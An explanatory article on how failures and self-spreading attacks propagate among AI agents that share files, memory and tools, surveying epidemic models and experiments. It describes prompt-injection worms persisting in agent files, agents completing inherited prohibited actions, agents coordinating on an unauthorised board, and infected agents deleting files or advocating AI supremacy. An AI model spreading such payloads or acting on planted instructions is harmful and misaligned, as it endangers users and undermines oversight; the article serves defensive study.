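# Contagion and cascade risk in networks of AI agents that share resources

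## What does it mean for a failure to spread among AI agents?

Contagion and cascade risk among AI agents is the risk that a failure in one agent causes failures in others. An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop, reading its inputs, choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools, and reading the result before it acts again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, found that organisations rarely set out to connect their agents to one another. The agents become connected anyway, because assistants that work for different employees open the same documents, calendars and codebases.

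An office might have twenty such assistants, one per employee, that answer mail, draft reports and keep notes. They never message each other, but all twenty read from and write to the same document store. The store is a shared resource, meaning anything that more than one agent can read or write, such as a file, a memory store, a tool server or a message board.

An assistant writes a false note in the shared store, saying that the finance department now accepts invoices without a purchase order. A second assistant reads the note, acts on it, and repeats the claim in a guide for new staff, where a third assistant finds it. This is an example of contagion, in which an affected agent affects others, which can then affect more.

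Something close to this kind of spread happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. As Reid and colleagues recount, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them that there was none.

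### Contagion, overload and common causes

Suppose instead that one assistant crashes halfway through a large job. The office software hands its work to the other nineteen, which send more requests to the store. The store slows down, and some assistants run past their time limits and fail as well, leaving still more work for the rest. This too is a cascade, because earlier failures cause later ones, but it spreads through overload, as in electricity grids, rather than through a false claim or harmful instruction passed between assistants. The weak points of such a system can be hard to spot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

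A common-cause failure doesn't require agents to interact, because a single outside cause affects them all. If all twenty assistants run on the same model, and the supplier releases an update overnight that makes the model misread dates, all twenty may book meetings in the wrong month by morning.

These events could look much the same on a dashboard that only counts failed assistants, but they need different remedies. Cutting the assistants off from each other's documents would stop the false claim about invoices from spreading but would do nothing about the dates. A faster store would relieve the overload but might help the false claim spread.

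Shared resources can also make a common-cause failure hard to tell apart from contagion. If an outsider uploads a document containing a harmful instruction, and all twenty assistants read and obey it, that is a common-cause failure as long as none of them writes the instruction anywhere else. Contagion begins when one assistant copies the instruction into a second document and another assistant reads and obeys it there. The number of affected agents can't show which of the two occurred, but a record of who wrote each document and who then read it often can.

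### The office drawn as a network

A network, or graph, consists of nodes and the links that join them. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node with far more links than average. The most faithful drawing of the office is an agent-resource network, which has two kinds of node, agents and resources, and a link wherever an agent uses a resource. A simpler drawing, the contact network, leaves out the resources and links any two agents that can affect each other through a shared resource. Most epidemic models start from the contact network.

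With a single store, the agent-resource network is a star in which the store has degree 20 and every assistant has degree 1. In the contact network of the same office, each assistant can affect the 19 others, which makes 190 links.

If the office replaces the store with four folders, one for each team of five, the agent-resource network still has 20 links. But the contact network splits into four separate groups with 10 links each, so a false claim that starts in one team cannot spread to another. If one assistant then takes over scheduling for the whole office, it needs access to the other three folders. This adds three links to the agent-resource network and reconnects the four groups. The scheduling assistant becomes a hub with 19 contacts, while every other assistant has four or five.

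| Layout of the office | Agent-resource links | Contact links | Largest possible outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store for all twenty | 20 | 190 | 20 |
| Four team folders | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Four folders, one assistant using all of them | 23 | 55 | 20 |

The last column shows only what is possible. In the third layout, a claim can leave its team only through the scheduling assistant, so if that assistant ignores the claim, the outbreak stays at five or fewer agents.

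The table also applies only if every agent can both read and write. An assistant that can only read a folder can pick up a false claim there but cannot pass it on through that folder, so an accurate diagram uses one-way links. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) draw a link only when one agent actually takes in another's output, and they keep these contacts separate from the larger set of paths that the available tools would allow. For example, an office might have 190 possible contacts but use only a dozen of them in a week.

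### Infection, recovery and reinfection

Epidemic models place every node in one of a few states. A susceptible node is clean but can become infected. An infected node carries whatever the modeller is tracking and can pass it on. A recovered node has stopped doing so. For AI agents, the modeller may be tracking a harmful instruction, a false claim or a pattern of behaviour, and "infected" does not imply damage to the model itself. In Wu and colleagues' account, the infection is in the text an agent is working from during one session, and the underlying model stays unchanged, so one session of a model can be infected while another is clean.

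They also add a state between susceptible and infected. An exposed session has received the harmful content but has not yet acted on it or repeated it. Exposure depends on which agents read the content, and infection depends on how those agents handle it. If fifteen assistants open the note about invoices and three follow it, the store has exposed fifteen and infected three.

The two standard models differ in what happens after recovery. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), a node that recovers becomes immune, so the infection eventually runs out of nodes to infect and disappears. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a node that recovers can become infected again. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) gives influenza as an example of an infection without long-lasting immunity and applies the same reasoning to computer viruses.

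An SIS infection can persist indefinitely, even if each node is infected only briefly. In the simplest version, every node is equally likely to meet every other. An infected node passes the infection on at rate β when all the others are clean, and it recovers at rate γ. If β is greater than γ, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β. For example, if an infected assistant would pass the claim to two colleagues a day when all of them are clean, and is corrected after a day on average, then about half of the office is infected at any time.

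Which model suits AI agents depends on what recovery involves. If a technician restarts an assistant with a clean memory but the false guide is still in the store, the assistant can read the guide and be misled again, as in the SIS model. Immunity would require a lasting change, such as a permanent filter against that claim. Wu and colleagues include a recovered state in their model, but it doesn't confer permanent immunity, and a reset session can become susceptible again.

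The choice can change a study's conclusions. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded that a computer virus will spread widely even at very low levels of infection. Lloyd and May reached a somewhat different result. According to eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, Lloyd pointed out that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model let an infected node catch the virus again and go on spreading it.

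Neither the SIR nor the SIS model is certain to fit AI agents. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted both to the share of language-model agents in a state of alarm over time in a simulated evacuation shelter. SIS fitted better than SIR, but even SIS did not reproduce both phases of the observed curve with a single pair of rates.

### The reproduction number and the size of an outbreak

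The reproduction number is the mean number of agents that one infected agent infects in an otherwise clean population. Suppose ten other assistants read an infected assistant's note before someone deletes it, and each has a one in five chance of adopting the claim and repeating it. The reproduction number is then 2. On average, one infected assistant infects two others, and those two infect about four more, until clean assistants start to run out. If better training cuts the chance to one in twenty, the reproduction number falls to 0.5. Each round of infections is then half the size of the previous one on average, and the whole outbreak averages about two assistants, including the first. In simple models, a reproduction number of one separates outbreaks that can keep growing from those that die out.

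This number can't be measured by testing a single agent, because it depends on how many others read what that agent writes and how soon someone intervenes. Wu and colleagues therefore treat it as something to estimate for each deployment.

The reproduction number is also only a mean. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated attacks that pass between agents through the material they share, and counted how many others each infected agent passed the attack to. Among agents infected early enough to have time to spread the attack, 43% infected nobody, and the most infectious 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading and describe it with a dispersion parameter, *k*. A value below one means that most agents infect few or none while a few infect many. A chain of infections can then easily die out at the start, even when the reproduction number is well above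 one, because the first infected agent happens to infect nobody.

The same caution applies to outbreak size, the number of agents ever infected from one start. Two hypothetical offices, each with twenty assistants, can have the same mean outbreak size but very different risks. In the first, which keeps its teams in separate folders, an outbreak infects five assistants four times out of five and four assistants otherwise. In the second, which has a single shared store, an outbreak stops at the first assistant four times out of five and otherwise infects all twenty. The mean is 4.8 in both, but the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.16 in the first office and about 58 in the second. A technician who can repair five assistants in a day could handle any outbreak in the first office within a day. In the second, one outbreak in five stops all work.

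### From computer viruses to AI agents

These models come from the study of disease. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied them to computer viruses in 1991, and *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) explains the work in plain language. In their models, an infected machine has some chance each day of infecting another, typically through the exchange of floppy disks, and some chance that its owner discovers the virus and cleans the machine. A cleaned machine can be infected again, so this is an SIS model. If infection is faster than cleaning, the virus may spread and then level off, or it may die out early. If cleaning is faster, the virus always dies out.

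IBM could compare this with records from several hundred thousand PCs over six years. Thousands of DOS viruses existed by 1995, but fewer than a tenth had turned up in a real incident on those PCs. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) explained the gap partly by the many viruses that were too weakly infectious to keep spreading. It also found that viruses spread more slowly than exponentially, which models could explain if people mostly exchanged software locally.

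In the IBM account, the Brain virus, first seen in 1987, spread on the floppy disks from which early PCs started up. As PCs with hard disks took over, people rarely ran a machine from a floppy disk for long, and Brain became rare because it had lost its route from one machine to the next. The internet later opened much wider routes. *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly*, an APS Physics news item on the work of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, remarked that a disease passes from person to person, whereas a digital virus can reach many computers at once from a single server. The office's document store, like that server, can pass a failure to many agents at once.

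Hammond and colleagues listed "network effects" among seven risk factors in systems of many AI agents. They use the term for consequences of how a network's nodes and connections fit together. A system can therefore work as intended when someone tests it alone and still contribute to harm in a network. They expect AI to make existing networks faster, more densely connected and, because software is easy to copy, larger. Their examples extend well beyond contagion, including changes in who connects to whom and the shared weaknesses of agents built on a few similar models, which would produce common-cause failures.

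Even Hammond and colleagues' example of spreading error is a borderline case under the definition. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round they asked it the same ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Errors accumulated because each rewrite was based on the one before, but no particular false claim had to be copied from one agent to the next.

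## How does a harmful state pass from one agent to another?

Each time the false claim about invoices spreads, an infected assistant writes it to the store, where it stays, and another assistant reads it, adopts it and writes it again.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar sequence for deliberate attacks. Harmful text reaches an agent, which saves the text or a reworded version of it in a file. When the agent later reads the file, the text returns to the model's input. The agent then sends affected output to a shared channel, where another agent reads it. The agent may reread the file long after saving it, because some agents reread a task file on a schedule without anyone asking them to. An infected agent can spread the text without choosing a target, just by doing its normal work in a place where other agents read.

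### Where a transmission can fail

Researchers have measured how often the separate steps succeed, but seldom all in one system. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated workplaces where each assistant had a private memory and assistants were connected only by the files their users exchanged. When infected assistants wrote a new file, they repeated the attacker's claim in 69% of cases and copied, word for word, the instruction to pass it on in 55%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. These figures come from a set-up that favoured the attacker, who ran an outside service that put a clean copy of the instruction into each new file. Without that service, the instruction degraded from one file to the next.

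The content must then last until an agent reads it. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants. The harmful text ended up in a file that the assistant loads at every start, and it survived five restarts in all 90 trials, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). By contrast, *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that they corrected false facts that conflicted with what they had learned in training.

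In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, reading limited the attack's spread more than any other step. Depending on the model, only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants opened carried the attack. Assistants that opened such a file usually adopted the claim, at rates from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In other systems, later steps can limit the spread more than reading does. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) planted a random marker in harmful content and tracked it through five leading agents. Every agent received the marker in every run, so any difference between them had to arise later, when they stored the content, passed it on or acted on it.

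An agent can also adopt a harmful state only in part. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, a filter could stop an assistant from running the harmful command, but the assistant still kept the text and sent it to others. *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier". A safety test that looks only for the harmful action would not flag it.

### From one transmission to a chain

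A transmission succeeds only if every step does, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an infected assistant has an 80% chance of writing the claim in a note, and the note has a 90% chance of still being there at the end of the week. A particular colleague's assistant has a 50% chance of opening the note and, if it does, a 70% chance of adopting the claim. The probability of transmission is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.25.

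If every later transmission has the same probability *q*, all *h* transmissions in a chain succeed with probability *q* to the power *h*. In the office, the claim gets through three transmissions in a row with probability 0.252³, or 1.6%. If the office pins the note where every assistant must open it, the chance of one transmission doubles to 0.504, but the chance of three in a row rises eightfold, to 12.8%. A filter that halved the probability of any one step in each transmission would cut the chance of three in a row to one eighth.

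*AgentWorm* allows a rough check of this rule. When the assistants had to put the harmful content into their own words, each hop had a 0.74 probability of succeeding if the previous hop had succeeded. Chains averaged 3.0 hops in tests that stopped at five. If the first hop always succeeds, the rule gives an average of 1 + 0.74 + 0.74² + 0.74³ + 0.74⁴, which is also about 3.0.

The rule assumes that *q* stays the same along the chain, but rewording can change it. In the same experiments, an order from a "coordinator" could turn into a suggestion from a peer after a few retellings. When the content travelled as an unchanged file or link, chains averaged more than four hops. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewording can also help an attack, since a summary may no longer match what a filter is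 looking for.

A real infected agent usually has more than one reader. *Share-Borne AI Virus* fitted the same kind of formula to whole outbreaks and estimated that an attack which had reached one hop reached the next with probability 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna and up to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These values are higher than the chance that a single read infected a clean assistant, which was at most 0.55 based on the figures above, because the attack reaches the next hop if any one of many reads succeeds.

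Sharma and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an agent becomes infected when it takes input from several infected ones. If each of three sources infects it with probability *p*, it escapes all three with probability (1 − *p*)³ and becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is 58% at *p* = 0.25. The formula treats the three chances as independent, which is doubtful for AI agents. An assistant that reliably filters out a claim, for example, will reject it from all three sources.

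Shared resources also break the independence in another way. Suppose ten assistants might open the note in the office example. On average, 2.5 of them become infected. The average would be the same if the infected assistant wrote ten separate messages, each with its own 80% chance of containing the claim and 90% chance of surviving. But the chance that nobody becomes infected is 29% with one note, compared with about 5% with ten messages, because all ten readers depend on the same note being there. A model that replaces the note with ten independent links therefore gives the correct average but greatly underestimates the chance of early extinction.

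### What carries the content

The channels differ mainly in who receives the content and how long it stays available.

| Channel | Who can receive the content | How long it stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The agents that the sender addresses | Often one session, unless the receiver saves it |
| Shared memory | Any agent whose task calls up the entry | Until someone deletes or corrects it |
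| Exchanged file | Anyone who opens the file or a copy | As long as any copy circulates |
| Tool server | Every agent that calls the tool | As long as the server returns it |
| Shared account | Every agent that logs in | Until someone changes the account's data |
| Unintended network | Any agent that can reach the sender's address | As long as the sending program runs |

Direct messages between agents are the most visible channel, but not necessarily the most dangerous. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks sent in these messages succeeded 31% of the time, while an attack hidden in an outside web service's response succeeded 44% of the time. The attacks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. Sharma and colleagues expect the risk to depend on the protocol as well. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, agents hand tasks to one another along defined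 routes, so one widely trusted agent can mislead many. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, may instead let harmful content persist in context that agents share. Sharma and colleagues proposed tests of these differences but did not measure them.

Shared memory can spread an error without an attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that serve several people and save what they learn in one shared store. In their example, a user explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent stores the definition. Another user then asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number. The researchers planted harmless conventions like this one and reran tasks that the agent had got right when the store was clean. The convention changed the result in 57% to 71% of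 runs.

The researchers paired each convention with a later task by hand, so those rates are weak evidence of how often such pairs occur in a real office. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The form of the memory seems to affect which errors carry over. An agent that looked up individual past records and reused them as examples adopted unsuitable rules for processing data, such as rounding, in about two-thirds of runs. An agent that read its whole conversation history in a Slack workspace did so in only 20% of runs, partly because such rules rarely matter when the output is a chat message.

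If one channel is closed, agents may pass a harmful state through another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Das and colleagues on agents whose system prompts gave them misaligned goals. When the experimenters switched off the agents' memory tool, some passed those goals on through shared files.

Sometimes the shared resource is the model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examined a system that used one language model call to process the observations of two robots, Alice and Bob, and choose actions for both. A harmful instruction that appeared only in Alice's surroundings could therefore change what Bob did. Giving each robot its own call stopped this, even though the two still shared a planner and a memory. Separate calls did not protect either robot from harmful instructions in its own surroundings. The result is only suggestive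 because each condition had five runs.

### Possible links and used links

A network model needs a rule for when two agents are linked, and Parisel (2026) offers a simple one in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. If agent U may write to a resource that agent V may read, there is a "directed resource meeting" from U to V, and U can affect V. The reverse link requires that V can write to something that U can read. Parisel treats direct messaging as two-way by default, because even a one-way request usually brings back a reply, which can carry harmful content.

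Under this rule, the number of links in the office depends heavily on permissions. If all twenty assistants can read from and write to the store, the 190 contact links become 380 one-way links. If all twenty can read but only five can write, there are 95 one-way links.

Parisel then removes links whose potential impact falls below a threshold that the organisation sets, based on how sensitive the resources are and how far apart they are in the organisation. This makes sense for deciding which permissions to review first, but is less suitable for estimating spread, because a false claim can cross the organisation through a series of links that each look unimportant.

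The rule finds possible links. Wu and colleagues count used links, which have to come from records of what agents actually read. Neither set is safe to use alone. Many possible links carry nothing, so a model built on them will tend to overstate an outbreak. Used links describe past behaviour, and a new task or an attacker can quickly bring an idle link into use.

A list of permissions can also miss links, because it covers only the resources that somebody thought to list. Even a complete list helps only if someone can act on it. One company can cut a link between two of its own agents, but Reid and colleagues note that control weakens once agents from several organisations share an environment, and that the open internet has no central authority.

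### The Tencent audit

Wu and colleagues at Tencent Zhuque Lab looked for unintended links between agents. They started from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. They asked whether agents taking the same test in parallel could exchange information, even though each was supposed to be working alone.

Researchers examined 14 deployment cases in 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, browse the web, operate desktops and phones, or handle business tasks. They mostly read source code and documentation, but also ran five practical tests.

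The program mini-SWE-agent runs coding agents and puts each run in its own Docker container, a sealed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer. But it doesn't give each container its own network, so on the researchers' machine two containers joined the same default one. The researchers started a small service in one container and read from it in the other. Three freshly generated markers arrived intact, although the receiving container had no copy of the file and an attempt to read before sending had failed. When the researchers switched off the receiver's network, the transfer stopped but the container otherwise kept working.

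Harbor also uses Docker but creates a separate network for each project, and the same kind of read timed out there. The standard templates in Inspect, an evaluation tool, turn networking off. A retail test in τ-bench built fresh data for each run.

Agents on separate networks can still affect each other if they share something above the network level, such as a website account. In WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, different browser sessions can use the same accounts and the same underlying site. An agent could leave text there that a later agent reads, even if the two never run at the same time. Wu and colleagues list this only as a candidate channel, because they inferred it from the code and the software limits which tasks run together. They also found that two attempts at scoring SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, could overwrite each other's files, which can spoil a result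 even if no agent reads the wrong thing.

The audit shows that links are possible but not whether agents would use them. No AI model took part in the container test, and the researchers supplied the address that an agent would have had to find itself. They also chose the 14 cases deliberately, so the results can't show how common such links are.

### What agents do with an inherited plan

The second half of the study measures adoption. Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios in which an agent takes over work that has already gone wrong. The scenarios include software releases, customer refunds, and medical email. Each gives the agent four tools. Two inspect the situation, one does something prohibited, and one resolves the task safely.

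Natural failures are too rare to collect on demand, so the researchers used a version of the Qwen-27B model with weakened refusals to produce an unsafe trajectory, meaning the record of a run so far. This record contains a harmful request, the model's reasoning, the results of both inspections and a call to the prohibited tool that has not yet gone through. The researchers gave it to a second model as that model's own recent history, with the single instruction "Continue". They counted harm only if a log outside the second model's control showed that the model had made a prohibited call itself.

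For comparison, the same models also faced a legitimate version of each task and, separately, the harmful request on its own with no history.

| Model | Legitimate task | Harmful request alone | Inherited trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of the inherited trajectory. Qwen already obeyed the harmful request in 18 of 20 scenarios, so the trajectory could add little. DeepSeek went from safe to harmful in nine scenarios and never from harmful to safe. A model that often refuses a harmful request may therefore still carry it out when it arrives as half-finished work. Two further models showed the same pattern when tested with the pending call written out as plain text.

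Wu and colleagues then cut the trajectories short to find out which part mattered. DeepSeek did no harm when it received a quarter, half or three-quarters of a trajectory, but did harm 85% of the time when it received the whole trajectory. The lack of harm in the shortened runs isn't evidence of good judgement, because DeepSeek either ran out of time or left the task unresolved in every one. In the shortened runs of GLM-5.3 Flash, all six cases of harm came from trajectories that ended in a complete tool call, and none of the 38 trajectories that broke off mid-thought led to harm. A concrete next action seems to pass between agents more easily than an unfinished argument for it.

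These percentages aren't transmission probabilities. Every model was given the trajectory, so the test didn't measure whether an agent would read it, and a trajectory that looks like the model's own history may be more persuasive than a note from another agent. On the other hand, the log didn't count models that would have repeated the plan to others without carrying it out. The trajectories were artificial and all came from one model, and each model ran each scenario only once per condition. Even the zeros are weak evidence of safety, because no harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

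The experiment also stopped after one handoff, so no model could pass the plan to a third. The researchers never sent a trajectory through the container network they had found. They observed no outbreak, and say that estimating the chance of one would require measuring contacts, adoption and recovery in the same deployment. They would use those measurements to calculate the next-generation matrix, a table of how many agents of each type one infected agent goes on to infect.

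## How far has contagion spread in experiments?

RogueHandoff-20 stopped after a single handoff. Other researchers have let infected agents interact with clean ones, so that a harmful state could pass through many agents in a row. The earliest of these experiments, from 2024, used models that have since been replaced, but they introduced the growth curve that later studies can be compared with.

### Random pairs and fast growth

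*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated the largest population, a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts text and images. In each round, the researchers randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner picked an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the answerer replied and stored the image. The researchers' only intervention was to put one harmful image in the album of one randomly chosen agent. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the agents carried the image and behaved harmfully.

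Random pairing explains the speed. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. Each round has one chat for every two agents. A chat can spread the image only if the questioner carries it and the answerer doesn't, which has probability *c*(1 − *c*), and the transmission then succeeds with probability β. If each carrier also loses the image with probability γ per round, the share of carriers changes on average by

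β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

in each round. At the start almost every partner is clean, so the number of carriers grows by a nearly constant percentage per round, which is exponential growth. Once half of the agents carry the image, half of the carriers' questions go to agents that already have it, and growth slows. The result is an S-shaped curve known as logistic growth.

This is the SIS model again, with the infection rate β halved because only questioners can infect. If β is greater than 2γ, where γ is the recovery rate, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β; otherwise the image disappears. Agents recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out of their fixed-length albums, so a longer album meant slower recovery.

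Under exponential growth, the time to infect a population grows with the logarithm of its size. If every possible transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 rounds longer than infecting a million. In the same case, the formula gives about 28 rounds to infect half of a million agents and 34 to infect 95%, slightly slower than the simulation. The result depends on carriers drawing a new partner from the whole population every round. An office assistant that always works with the same four colleagues would soon have no uninfected colleagues left to infect.

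In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) found a similar curve with text instead of images. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, and infected one agent by replacing its instructions. A town of 10 was fully infected after 4.7 turns and a town of 50 after about 10.7, so a town five times as large took little more than twice as long to infect.

The spread depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent looked up only three memories at a time, ranked by relevance, recency and importance. The infection took over the towns when the attack inflated the importance score of the harmful text. Without the inflated score, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero because the text no longer reached the model's input.

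Lee and Tiwari also tested pipelines, in which each agent hands its work to the next. The harmful text started in an email, a web page or a PDF that the first agent read. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier messages than when they saw the whole history, because one agent that dropped the text could break the chain. GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it copied the text more completely once infected. A model of how attacks spread therefore needs separate numbers for how easily an agent is infected and how infectious it then becomes.

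Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's email worm, also first published in 2024, spread through a slower channel. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the email assistants automatically filed incoming mail in a searchable index and looked up old messages when they drafted new ones. If a search returned the harmful email, the assistant could reproduce its text in outgoing mail, and the recipient's assistant would then file it too. Contact therefore depended both on who wrote to whom and on whether an assistant retrieved the harmful message when writing a later draft.

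### Teams of coding agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that in systems like the email worm, the storage does much of the copying because it keeps incoming text word for word. Their study, from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, instead looked at ideas that spread because agents adopt them and pass them on in ordinary messages.

The first setting was a team of six coding agents with a shared workspace and 30 turns each. One agent began with instructions to hold a belief and spread it, and it could only send private messages. The beliefs ranged from concern for whales or AI welfare to one country's supremacy or AI's supremacy over humans.

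At the end, the researchers told the other five agents that their context was about to be erased and gave each a last chance to write in its memory file. A separate model scored the files from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the belief, so an agent that just read the messages or replied politely did not count.

The two benign beliefs spread in nearly every model. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infection also changed what the agents did. A team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents infected with AI supremacy wrote manifestos into shared files and discussed "purging" teammates that had not joined. More serious actions were rare, but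 in one trial out of 20, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it.

In the standard layout, the first agent could message all five others and caused many of the infections directly. Five infections from one sender are only one generation of spread, so they provide little evidence about whether newly infected agents can pass the belief on. The researchers therefore tried a layout in which the first agent could reach only one teammate, and that teammate could reach the other four. Adoption was low because the belief usually failed to spread from that teammate to the others.

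Papadopoulos and colleagues also question how much an attacker would gain from infecting a whole team, since controlling one agent in a shared workspace already gives access to the underlying machine. Spread would matter more in a company where the agent with the valuable permissions is several hops from any agent that outsiders can contact.

### Chains that survive a wiped context

The second setting tested longer chains. Each agent had its own isolated computer with a memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which holds the agent's personality and standing instructions. The software inserts SOUL.md into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of every session. A clean agent and an infected one each had ten turns in which they could exchange messages. The researchers then erased the conversation, so the infection could survive only in the files.

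The researchers kept the number of meetings the same at every hop. For example, if two out of ten clean agents became infected, each of those two would meet five new clean agents at the next hop. The share infected at each hop therefore estimates the chance of transmission per meeting at that point in the chain. If the chance is 50%, an infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than two clean ones. The design can't show how large an outbreak would become, because the researchers supplied new clean agents at each hop.

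Four of the payloads (the harmful texts that the researchers introduced) contained instructions for agents to carry out, ranging from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. All four payloads lasted 20 hops in a longer test where SOUL.md was the only file that carried over.

Beliefs were less stable. Some lasted ten hops almost intact, but others changed as they spread. A demand for AI rights shrank to a practice of treating the next agent as real, and a claim of American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on a certain type of computer. Infection rates did not fall as the original belief faded, so counting infected agents alone would not have revealed the change.

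The file that held the harmful text made a large difference to whether it spread.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed at the sender | Failed at the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | First agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

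An agent that had saved the text in an ordinary file often began its next session without mentioning it, and so didn't pass it on. When those cases are excluded, transmission succeeded about 71% of the time for agents that had written the text into SOUL.md and 55% of the time for those that had used another file. That gap is much smaller than the one between 55% and 17%, so the choice of file mainly affected whether an agent mentioned the text, rather than whether its partner then picked it up.

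### Differences between models, and a short warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned their payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so their results for other models partly show how well those payloads transfer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the payload in its SOUL.md, the model removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was blank. Resistance to one harmful text is weak evidence of resistance to another. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Haiku 4.5 had adopted AI supremacy in the coding team, but both could be infected with the action payloads, about equally easily.

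Agents with a blank SOUL.md and no task were the easiest to infect. Coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents worked on the task and never mentioned the harmful text. When the prompt described the channel as a social network, clean agents trusted the messages less and infection rates fell.

The most effective change was adding a short paragraph to SOUL.md. In it, the researchers warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This stopped the action payloads completely. In some conversations, the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to remove the infectious text from its own file.

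The researchers then tried more than 150 payloads against warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop. In a few cases the warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. This is good evidence that the warning works against payloads of this kind, which had to include an open request to pass them on. It is weaker evidence that the warning would stop a false claim that agents repeat because they believe it, such as the note about invoices, since nothing in such a claim matches the warning. The researchers also couldn't rule out that a more sophisticated attack would succeed despite the warning.

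Payloads that spread well in private conversations failed on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. To pass a payload on, an agent had to read an infected post, save the content, lose its context and then write a post that infected another agent. Some posts infected a first reader, but no payload infected a second agent, even when the content was harmless and SOUL.md was blank. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of private messages, and other posts competed for their attention. Infected agents also diluted the original message when they wrote their own posts.

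The researchers got about 60% success over one hop with Gemini 3 Flash, but only when a program that the agent installed replaced its SOUL.md directly, so the agent didn't have to copy the text faithfully. They didn't test further hops.

### Assistants linked only by files

The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* read or wrote files only when their users asked them to. The main test used 36 small scenarios from work and private life, each with 3 to 12 assistants and 10 to 20 time steps. Each run began with one infected file in one assistant's workspace. An assistant counted as infected once its memory held the attacker's claim.

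A second test ran each model once in each of three larger scenarios, which had 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps each. Every run began with three infected files, held by three different assistants.

| Model | Small scenarios: assistants infected | Small scenarios: runs reaching a fourth hop | Large scenarios: assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
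| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
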